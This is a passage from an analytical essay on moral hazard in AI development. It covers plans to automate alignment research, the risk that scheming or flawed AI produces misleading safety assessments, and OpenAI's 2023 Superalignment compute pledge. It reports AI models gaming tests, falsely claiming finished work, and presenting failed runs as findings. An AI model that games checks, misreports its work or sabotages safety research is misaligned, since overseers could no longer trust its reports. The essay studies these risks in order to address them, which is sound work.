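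Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, argue that writers on geoengineering generally misapply the term "moral hazard", and that this may explain why experiments have had trouble detecting the expected effects. They distinguish it from "morale hazard", an older insurance term. In a message to a geoengineering discussion group, Lockley (2021) summarised moral hazard as malfeasance and morale hazard as recklessness. Economists use "moral hazard" more broadly, since Pauly's insured patients were guilty of neither. *Nature* readers who took the 1996 article as permission to do nothing may not have been guilty of either.

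*What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard* uses the economists' definition of moral hazard, which concerns insured people, and treats the climate case as only analogous. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* also calls the term a misnomer and prefers to say that geoengineering "crowds out" emission cuts, but it considers the effect real. Comparing the climate case with each part of the economists' definition would be a fuller test of whether the term fits.

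Much of the loss falls on others, since the people who delay and the people harmed by the delay largely belong to different generations. But later generations never contracted to insure earlier ones. Today's emissions would harm later generations whether or not anyone had promised removal, which makes the damage an externality, a harm to outsiders. The strict definition of moral hazard fits some people alive today better. A low-lying country that accepts weaker cuts from its neighbours because they promise removal later is relying on them to follow through, and it loses if they fail.

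Hidden action is mostly absent, because governments report their emissions and outsiders can check them. The reliance on removal was easier to miss. Anderson and Peters note that modellers generally reported emissions net of removal, which unintentionally concealed how much removal they had assumed, and that many policymakers were unaware of it. An insurer that discovers carelessness can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy, but people born in 2040 will be able to read what governments did in 2020 without having any way to penalise them.

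The last part of the definition, that the promise leads to less care, remains unproven. Governments were slow to cut emissions before most of them had heard of BECCS, and they might have been just as slow without it. The case is better described as an ordinary externality combined with an unenforceable promise to the next generation than as moral hazard in the strict sense. The distinction affects the remedy, because a tax on emissions would make today's emitters pay for the damage even if nobody had ever promised carbon removal, while a rule about promises would leave the externality in place.

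### Promises that fall due after the promisers have left

The usual remedies for moral hazard depend on the decision-maker still being there when the loss occurs. A deductible encourages a homeowner to be careful because the homeowner will have to pay it. A minister who promises large-scale carbon removal by 2050 will probably have retired by then, and may not even be embarrassed if it fails. The minister's successors did not make the promise and can renew it with little consequence for themselves, much as successive Ohio regulators each left Home State's bad loans to the next.

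Carbon dioxide removal will probably exist in 2050, but in smaller amounts than the plans required, so there will be no particular day on which it fails to arrive. By the time everyone agrees that there is too little, the carbon dioxide will already be in the air, and cutting emissions will prevent only further damage. This is worse than the developer's position in the worked example, where the dangerous step still lay ahead when the tool failed to appear.

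People who want to hold governments to these promises therefore have to do it early, using what they can see at the time. They can check whether a government has set money aside, whether it is buying removals while they are still expensive, and above all whether it changes its plans when progress falls short. Countries' removal pledges for 2050 are already 5.2 billion tonnes a year below the level in the most ambitious scenarios. A government that was sincerely counting on removal would respond by paying for more of it or by cutting emissions faster. A government that does neither is using the promise as a reason to wait, even though it knows removal is behind schedule.

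An AI developer that expects an automated researcher within a few years is making a promise that comes due much sooner than a promise of cleaner technology. Its current managers may well still be in charge when the tool succeeds or fails, so a contract or a law could hold them to that promise.

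## The plan to turn AI labour to safety research when progress speeds up

A developer that waits for automated alignment is counting on AI becoming good at safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and on people being able to tell whether the research is right. If AI doesn't become good at the research in time, the developer will have gained nothing by waiting, and if people can't tell whether the research is right, the developer won't know whether to go ahead or hold back.

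### How the plan would work

In 2022, Jan Leike proposed an early version of the plan, a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Carlsmith uses it for his own intermediate target, an automated researcher as good as the best human experts. People could let the automated researcher work, read its results as they appeared, and step in only when they found a problem.

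Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in a February 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that she expects a "crunch time" that starts when AI does all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take one or two years, or even six months. At first, AI would be able to do a great deal of research but perhaps not yet able to escape human control.

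Under the plan, developers would first have to notice that this period had begun. They would then move as much AI labour as possible from capability research, which makes AI more powerful, to work that protects people from the next generation of systems. That generation would help control the one after it, and so on. Cotra would also use AI to find software flaws before attackers do, prepare for pandemics, and help people negotiate. She said the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe.

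She compared this to policing, where cars help criminals get away but also help the police catch them. She acknowledged that society had longer to adapt to cars than the perhaps twelve months it might have to adapt to AI.

Foundations could take part by paying for computation instead of salaries. Open Philanthropy was spending more than 80% of its grant money on salaries, and Cotra thought that within a few years AI might do better work than most of the people it funded. A foundation might therefore keep billions of dollars ready to spend on AI labour during crunch time. But it would face practical obstacles. A proposal at Open Philanthropy could pass through as many as four layers of approval, and staff might hesitate to spend $10 billion on what could be a false alarm. AI companies might also refuse to sell access to their best models when everyone wanted the computing power.

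Cotra wants to slow down as well as carry out the plan. If going from automated research to vastly superhuman AI would normally take one year, she would rather it took ten or twenty. She treats a pause as a matter of degree, since anywhere from none to all of AI labour can go into making AI more capable. Moving that labour to safety delays the danger and gives people something useful to do with the extra time.

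If the plan fails, she thinks the most likely reason is that companies will not move enough labour to safety research. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people, and with rivals close behind, might assign only 100 of them to safety. None of the companies had said what fraction they would move. In the terms of the worked example, moving labour is a partial form of holding back, because the company gives up some of its lead and most of the benefit goes to other people. A company that bears 5% of the harm has little reason to move labour unless someone forces it to.

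A law could require companies to devote, say, half of their computing power to safety, but Cotra doubts that regulators have the expertise to decide what counts as safety research. For example, a method for making models follow instructions more reliably is safety research that also improves the product.

### How much research the plan could add

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, has roughly estimated the benefit. In a scenario he called quite optimistic, AI makes research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for the next. Those two years would bring 13 years' worth of progress, or 11 more than usual. Greenblatt assumed that half of the benefit would be lost to delays in fitting AI into real projects, safety precautions, and the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work. That leaves five and a half extra years, which he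 rounded to six.

The result is sensitive to each of these assumptions:

| Assumptions | Extra years of safety research |
|---|---|
| One year at 3×, one year at 10×, half the benefit lost | 5.5 |
| The same, but three-quarters of the benefit lost | 2.8 |
| The same as the first row, but only three months at 10× | 2.1 |
| The same as the first row, but no time at 10× | 1.0 |
| The same as the first row, but two years at 10× | 10.0 |

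Most of the benefit comes from the year at ten times the usual speed, when the systems doing the research would also be at their most dangerous. If people could not safely use them, or if a company replaced them with something stronger after three months, the plan would add about two years of research instead of six.

What capability researchers do in the meantime matters just as much. If they got the same speed-ups and lost none of the benefit, they would make 13 years of progress in two years, while safety researchers made seven and a half. Safety research would fall behind despite speeding up. A developer that stayed at the tenfold stage instead of building the next system would get another five and a half years' worth of safety research for each year it waited. Most of the plan's value therefore depends on whether the developer is willing to hold back once it has the tool.

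Some people hope for much more from the plan. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) sketches a minimal scenario for avoiding catastrophe in which a leading project uses its best model to compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and imagines advising a company that expects human-level AI by 2027 but will delay by at most three months. At Greenblatt's tenfold speed, with half the benefit lost, three months would produce less than a year and a half of research.

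### Whether safety research would speed up in time

Carlsmith argues that an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert alignment research, and would eventually need to do some to control its own successors. So someone would probably have an AI that could do this research for at least a while before any loss of control, though they might not be able to get it to do the research safely.

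The order in which AI speeds up different kinds of research also matters. If capability research became ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, developers would make 20 years of progress on capabilities between those dates, while alignment researchers would make perhaps two or three.

One forecast of whether AI will speed up safety or capability research first rates five areas of each on seven factors, such as how much the work depends on new ideas and how easily people can judge the results. The forecaster combined personal judgements with ratings from three AI models. On a ten-point scale of how easily AI could speed up the work, capability research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. The forecaster concluded that most areas of capability research would become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research did. Building the software that lets models act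 as agents and making training more efficient scored highest, and alignment theory scored lowest.

The main reason is that capability research gets better feedback. Someone who makes training more efficient can measure the saving at once, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress in alignment theory. This difference accounts for about 1.2 points of the gap between the averages, which is nearly all of it. Capability research also gets more commercial investment, needs fewer new insights, and gives a misaligned AI less reason to sabotage it. But it depends more on computing power, which extra AI researchers cannot supply, and this offsets almost all of those three advantages.

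The forecaster spent about a week on the exercise and warned readers not to rely on it much. The weights are guesses, and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up everything at nearly the same time. But the scores suggest that effort would help most in making safety research easier to judge, because the two averages would be almost equal if people could judge it as easily as capability research.

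A researcher who commented on the forecast thought it overlooked an advantage of safety research. Even when an AI can reliably complete tasks that take a week, many safety experiments can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. To find out whether a change has made that AI more capable, developers have to give it even longer tasks and wait for the results, or find a quicker test that predicts them. Safety researchers already rely on shorter substitutes because nobody can run the ultimate test, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it did. The forecaster accepted that the commenter knew more about this. The argument does not apply to all capability research, because developers can measure efficiency without running long tasks. It also does not show that the short safety tests measure the right thing.

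Cotra worries about an AI that is brilliant at improving AI but poor at everything else. Developers would then see progress accelerate but have no AI they could use for protective work. She takes some comfort in how closely much safety research resembles ordinary AI research, and in the fact that the people she knows who get the largest speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. She expects AI to be less help with moral philosophy, negotiation and policy. During crunch time, developers could also use AI to improve AI's weak areas, if they were willing to spend the few months they had on that.

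The plan fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks. Cotra thinks it needs a period of at least six months to a year that people can see coming. She would like companies to publish evidence of how much AI is speeding up their research, because rumours in San Francisco are not enough to justify costly decisions elsewhere.

### Whether anyone could tell that the research was right

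A tool that is ready in time may still produce wrong answers. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how this could happen even if no AI was scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

Under the plan, each generation of AI systems would work with people to study how to align the next. This research would lead to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer would deploy that system, which would then help to assess its own successor.

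This process can fail if the AI sabotages the research. The researchers might also fail to find a way to align the next system, but they would at least know this and could hold back. Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on a worse possibility, that the researchers fail but the assessment wrongly indicates that they have succeeded.

Their argument starts with the kind of judgement that alignment research requires. Experts can agree on whether a proof is correct or a program runs, but they often disagree about what an experiment on a small model implies for a much more capable one. On some questions of this kind, human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it, and experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because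 the decisive experiment is to deploy the system, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

People who train an AI to do this research will reward work that looks right to them. Where their judgement is flawed, the AI will learn to make the mistakes they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. For example, it might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would have to search for such errors in far more research than people could produce, and some of that research might rest on arguments the reviewers could not follow.

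Researchers then combine their results, and an assumption shared across studies can make them overconfident even if every result is reported accurately. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being a schemer before testing. Ten studies examine it, each of which is certain to clear an honest system but also has a 50% chance of clearing a scheming one. All ten clear it. If the studies are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If there is instead a one-in-ten chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them clear any system, the chance of scheming is about 9%, more than ninety times as high.

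Research done by AI is especially prone to shared errors because many copies of the same model may do the work, with the same training and probably the same blind spots. Human reviewers share blind spots too. Choosing a few key studies instead of combining hundreds would simplify the calculation, but someone would have to choose them, and if an AI did so, its judgement would also need checking.

Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how likely a misleading assessment is, and human safety research is open to many of the same errors. They do give some evidence that AI already misreports its work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks become harder to check.

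### Why hidden errors destroy option value

Waiting for a survey helped the government because it would not build the dam if the result was bad. Suppose instead that the survey fails to detect a bad dam with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 5 − 3*q* − *c*, where *c* is the loss from delay, compared with 2 for building immediately. If the survey is always right, waiting makes sense when the loss from delay is less than 3. If it misses half of the bad dams, the loss must be less than 1.5. If it misses all of them, waiting has no benefit, even if the government would cancel a dam it knew to be bad.

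A safety assessment does the same job for an AI developer. The developer may have promised to hold back, set money aside for the delay and given its safety team a veto, but none of this helps if the assessment clears a dangerous system. In the worked example, waiting became worse than working now once about 19% of apparent successes were false. The developer in that example bore every cost, so making developers liable would not solve the problem by itself, though it would give them a reason to pay for better checks.

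A misleading assessment also makes moral hazard harder to detect. A developer that would bear little of the harm from a failure has less reason to look for flaws in an assessment that allows it to deploy. After a failure, it could truthfully say that the research had supported its decision, so to detect moral hazard an outsider would need to know how hard the developer had tried to prove the assessment wrong.

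### Ways to make the research easier to check

As one remedy, Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI on tasks people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks people cannot check. For example, researchers could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the AI may learn to predict the wrong thing. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to check the harder task.

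"Scalable oversight" aims to improve checking by using AI to help people supervise AI. In one version, two AI systems debate a question and a person judges the point that decides the debate. In others, the AI breaks a hard question into parts that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in these methods. Some of the parts will still require difficult judgement, and nobody has a satisfactory way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

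Several proposed experiments would measure how serious these problems are. One team could use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. Researchers could also give an AI the records of a project that finished after the AI's training data ends, and compare its conclusions with what people found. Non-experts could use AI to help them judge work in a field where experts already know the answer. Another proposal is to have AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments, which people would have time to examine properly.

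Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much alignment research is easier to check than this. He divides research into work that improves a number, ordinary science, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Much capability research is of the first kind. He puts most experimental alignment research in the second, which is why he wants to automate it first. Automated researchers could then test scalable oversight before anyone relied on AI for conceptual questions.

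He also recommends examining the AI that does the research as well as its results. Researchers can study how it behaves on tasks they can check, and try to understand its internal workings. He thinks relying on the results alone has limits. For example, he doubts that AI assistance could enable untrained online workers to judge new string theory research.

AI companies have commercial reasons to solve parts of this problem, since customers also want to know whether an AI's work is correct. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but notes that mistakes in other fields may matter less and that the solutions may come too late. If an AI is scheming, the checks also have to work against an intelligent opponent that may hold back its best work. Carlsmith would prefer to prevent or detect scheming, and finds the idea of extracting good research from a scheming AI "quite scary".

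His remedies need time and money as well as ideas. Companies have to collect examples of good alignment research, which are scarce because the field is young, and assign enough staff and computing power. He says he has no clever answers to these practical problems and that people need to do the work.

### What AI can do in research now

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research on a problem with a clear score. The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if the strong model reaches its full ability.

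According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In the experiment's technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

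The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the models in the experiment were small and that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The experiment therefore supports both sides. AI made very fast progress on a task with a measurable score, as Carlsmith would expect, but the score turned out to be a poor guide to whether the method would work on a production model. In this case, Anthropic could find that out safely by trying the method on a larger model.

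A follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026 had better results. AI systems looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, and compliance with users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and it also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in a separate test with longer conversations. This is good evidence that AI can already improve the alignment of present-day models, but it does not yet include a test on a model that people cannot judge.

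Companies are also using AI for much of their other research. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called it the automated research intern he had wanted. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI figures showing that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI said people remained central to AI development.

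Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested whether AI can do its staff's work. In the first round, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks.

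One of their mistakes resembles what Bowkis and colleagues fear. GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An expert caught the error, but someone reading only the conclusion might have believed it.

Epoch published another round in November 2026, covering six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people,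 which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AI to check AI work.

On this evidence, much of the AI capability needed to automate safety research already exists for work with clear measures of success. Models are still worse at the harder task of judging what results mean. A developer can no longer claim that it must wait for better AI before automating any safety research, though it can reasonably say that people still have to check the conclusions.

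### Work that has to start early

Some safety work can wait for better AI. A team with a coding-heavy project of six months or more might write a detailed plan for it, then work on other things until AI can carry it out. The team could complete ten small projects in six months and the large one in another two, when it might otherwise have spent seven months on the large one alone. The astronomers' reasoning about faster computers is just as sound here if the large project is not urgent.

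The same reasoning favours preparing for the AI that will do the postponed work. Safety teams can already automate routine jobs that people have designed, such as writing tests for dangerous behaviour or training one model to monitor another for signs of sabotage. They can build these systems so that a new model can take over the work as soon as it is available. If they start only then, they will lose part of a short period to setting up, one of the losses Greenblatt allowed for. Later AI may replace most of what they build, but a head start of even a few months could matter when each month brings several months' worth of research.

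Teams also need measures of success that an AI cannot easily cheat. People will have little time to choose among thousands of proposals from automated researchers and will have to narrow them down by score, so a poor measure would mislead the whole effort. Better measures would also bring safety research closer to capability research on the factor that explains most of the gap between them in the forecast. A useful test of readiness is whether a team could spend $1 billion on computing power for a safety method and predict how much safer the result would be.

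Hobbhahn lists safeguards that should be in place before an AI can replace a top researcher. They include AI reasoning that people can read and that reflects the model's real reasons, monitors that check this reasoning and the model's actions, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model. He originally wrote that a plan without the most important items would very likely end in catastrophe. After a commenter objected that one good safeguard might be enough for the first automated researchers, Hobbhahn agreed that he should have said the risk would be unacceptably high. A company cannot add most of these safeguards in a few weeks. Cotra makes the same point about physical preparations such as stockpiles of protective equipment, which take a long time to build however clever the AI is.

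The value of early human research depends on how it combines with AI labour. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 online post, compares two models. In the additive model, people do some of the necessary research and AI does the rest. If people contribute 5 units and AI contributes 100, doubling the human part raises the total only from 105 to 110. In the multiplicative model, AI does the research but people direct and judge it, so the useful output is their understanding multiplied by the AI's effort. Doubling human understanding then doubles the output.

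One commenter on the post agreed that supervision would limit progress but disagreed about how to prepare. They argued that becoming an expert in a particular problem would help only with that problem, while better oversight methods would let people use more powerful AI on every problem without taking more risk. The post's writer answered that nobody can measure that risk properly without more of the basic research that the commenter considered less urgent. Another commenter found AI useful only on questions they could almost answer already, because they could then recognise a bad answer.

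The multiplicative model fits the evidence better for now, since an expert had to catch GPT-6 Astra's mistake about its failed runs. It may stop fitting if AI becomes a reliable judge of research. The commenter who favoured oversight also suggested a way to divide the early work that makes sense under either model. People should work on what they need to use AI safely, on conceptual and policy questions that AI will be slow to help with, and on problems that a few years of effort could make solvable by AI. These last problems have what Ord called serial depth, because AI cannot start on them until people have finished the earlier steps.

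Companies also need to get used to giving safety a larger share of their resources early on. Cotra doubts that a large corporation would suddenly move most of its AI labour to safety in the middle of a race. She would like the share to rise steadily as AI improves, and companies to report how much of their staff time and computing power goes to safety. Outsiders could then compare what a company does with what it promised, as they can with OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its computing power.

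## OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence. Ten months later it dissolved the team it had set up to lead the work. Outsiders know roughly what OpenAI promised but still cannot tell whether it kept the promise. Holmstrom modelled this difficulty, in which one party relies on another's effort but cannot see it.

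### The wording of the promise

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that researcher's work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead a new Superalignment team with Jan Leike, who had proposed an early version of the plan in 2022. OpenAI said that, over those four years, it would put 20% of the computing power it had already secured towards this work.

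The fifth applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI has bought far more since. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year. If capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and 0.7% after three.

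OpenAI also gave no schedule. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before July 2026 without breaking its promise.

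OpenAI also did not promise to hold back if the research failed. It wrote in a footnote that it hoped its findings would help it and other researchers "plan appropriately" if it lacked very high confidence in its solutions.

### How the programme ended

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the problem on which Anthropic later tested its automated researchers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

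Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised share. The team depended on the ordinary research budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. One source said the shortage had stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

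The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI then rehired him. Another said the team had been short of computing power since it started in July. A quarrel among the leaders could explain a shortage that began in November, but not one that began in July.

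OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already publicly thanked Leike and written that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe.

That summer, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced. The three statements differ in both the amount and the purpose:

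| Statement | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of the computing power secured by then, over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured, over several years | AI safety across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

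OpenAI's answer is partly right. In 2023 it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it never promised the computing power to that team alone. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to that. Counting all safety work makes the promise much easier to keep. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That monitoring may be worthwhile, but it is not research on how to align later systems.

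### Who could hold OpenAI to its promise

A principal needs to see what the agent does and be able to respond. The public had the most at stake but had no contract with OpenAI and no access to its records. Officials relied to some extent on promises like this one. The senators described AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House as an important step towards building trust, but when they asked about the promised fifth of computing power, they received an assurance without figures.

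The board had the authority to demand figures and to replace the executives who refused the team's requests. But after Altman's return, Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Investors also had some influence over OpenAI, but they stood to profit from the products the same chips could support.

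The researchers came closest to having a bargain with OpenAI. The company made the promise in an announcement that also invited engineers to apply, and some who joined may have turned down other work because of the promise. They could see that the computing power had not arrived, but their main way to penalise the company was to leave. Employees who left risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign, or later broke, an agreement not to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, was embarrassed by it, and would have it changed. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. In its reply to the senators, OpenAI said it would no longer enforce most of these agreements.

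OpenAI lost staff over the episode. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in the months before his article. Fortune (2024) listed John Schulman, another co-founder, among those who had left by August. Some of these people may have left for reasons unrelated to computing power. OpenAI also received bad publicity, but the promise carried no financial penalty. The company's spending on computing power has continued to grow about threefold a year, so the affair does not seem to have put off its financial backers.

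### Why an imperfect measure is worth having

Holmstrom argued for monitoring in 1979 on the grounds that a contract should use a second signal, such as a report on how the agent spent its time, whenever it carries information about the agent's effort that the result does not. This holds even if the signal is often wrong. If the signal adds no information about effort, the contract should ignore it, because tying pay to it would only expose the agent to more luck.

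In symbols, *y* is useless when the joint probability of the two signals has the form

*f*(*x*, *y* | *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*).

For any given result *x*, effort then makes no difference to *y*.

Safety outcomes provided almost no evidence of how hard OpenAI was working on Superalignment. Superintelligence did not exist in May 2024, so there was no catastrophe to prevent, whether the team received 20% of the computing power or 1%. Anyone judging OpenAI's effort had to look at it directly, and the share of computing power was one of the best signals available.

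Even an inexact measure can be useful. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to be keeping or breaking its promise, and an audit gives the right answer four times out of five. If one audit finds a shortfall, the probability that the company is breaking its promise rises to 80%. If three independent audits all find one, it rises above 98%. Former employees' testimony is also evidence, so agreements that discourage them from speaking deprive the public of it.

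### When only one kind of research pays

Companies do several kinds of research, and effort on some kinds is harder to reward than effort on others. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If teachers earn more when their pupils get higher test scores, they may spend more time on the tested material and less on encouraging curiosity. A stronger reward for a measurable task can therefore make people neglect a task that can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary may then be better than a bonus. Giving the two kinds of task to different people can also help.

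For an AI company, capability research is the task with measurable results and paying customers. Suppose that a company has 100 units of computing power, of which it gives *c* to capability research and *s* to safety research. The total benefit to everyone is

20√*c* + 10√*s*.

The square roots mean that each extra unit of computing power adds less benefit than the one before. The total benefit is highest when *c*/*s* is (20/10)², or 4. The company should therefore use 80 units for capability research and 20 for safety research, for a total of about 224.

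But suppose the company gets all the benefit from capability research and only 5% of the benefit from safety research. Its own benefit is 20√*c* + 0.5√*s*, which is highest when *c*/*s* is 1,600. It therefore spends less than 0.1 on safety research and gains about 200, compared with 181 if it spent 20. The total benefit to everyone falls from 224 to 202.

A promise to spend 20 on safety would change the company's decision only if the penalty for breaking it were more than about 19. If outsiders could prove a broken promise only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be about 190. OpenAI's promise had no formal penalty, so it depended on the company's good intentions and its concern for its reputation.

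Even a large and certain penalty for missing the target would not work if the company could decide what counted as safety research. It could relabel 20 units of product work and meet the target without changing what it did. The company would focus on the share of computing power, which is measurable, and neglect the usefulness of the research.

Weakening the reward for capability research would also change the split. If the company collected only 5% of the benefit from each kind of research, it would again choose 80 and 20, though it would have less reason to do either well. Another remedy, which follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about giving the tasks to different people, is a separate safety team with guaranteed computing power. OpenAI created a separate team, but let executives who also had to supply the rest of the company's research decide how much computing power it got.

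Limiting one kind of capability research does not necessarily free computing power for safety either. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% the following week. Greater use of other models offset about 85% of the fall.

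### Whether the shortfall was moral hazard

Two parts of the definition of moral hazard fit this case. Other people would bear most of the loss from a misaligned superintelligence, and most of them could not see how OpenAI used its chips. The third part, that OpenAI took less care as a result, is uncertain because it may have had honest reasons for giving the team less computing power than expected.

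OpenAI may have found better ways to make AI safe. If Altman and Brockman believed that tests on real models would teach them more than the team's research, a responsible planner with the same belief would also have moved the computing power. Spreading safety researchers across the company might help too. Holmes took this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

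OpenAI might also have concluded that it had been unwise to promise a fixed share so early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled this kind of commitment during a period of very fast AI progress. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing the share before knowing how productive safety research would be made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety research also advanced capabilities. This weakens the general case for keeping the share flexible, but the excuse could still hold because much safety research does advance capabilities.

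A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's research teams together wanted more chips than the company had, and executives may have turned down most requests. Its leaders may also have overestimated in July 2023 how much computing power they could spare. Neither explanation requires that they cared less about a loss that would fall on others.

The refused requests are the best evidence against OpenAI, because they show that the team had a use for more computing power. The company's silence about the figures is weaker evidence. If OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have had good reason to publish the percentage of its 2023 computing power that it had used for alignment research, and it could have done so without revealing how many chips it owned. But companies keep many harmless figures private.

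On this evidence, OpenAI let down a team that had reason to expect much more computing power. The evidence does not show that the company neglected alignment as a whole, or that it did so because other people would bear the loss. To settle whether it kept the promise, OpenAI would have to publish how much of its 2023 stock of computing power went to superintelligence alignment each quarter, separately from testing and monitoring current products.

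Explaining a shortfall would require knowing how often executives refused each team's requests for computing power. If they refused other teams equally often, scarcity would be the likely cause. The charge of moral hazard would be much stronger if they refused the safety team much more often and gave the chips to product work. Records of how OpenAI used the chips instead would also show whether executives had found a better alignment project. OpenAI can still give a full account when the four years end in July 2027.

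### What AI companies publish now

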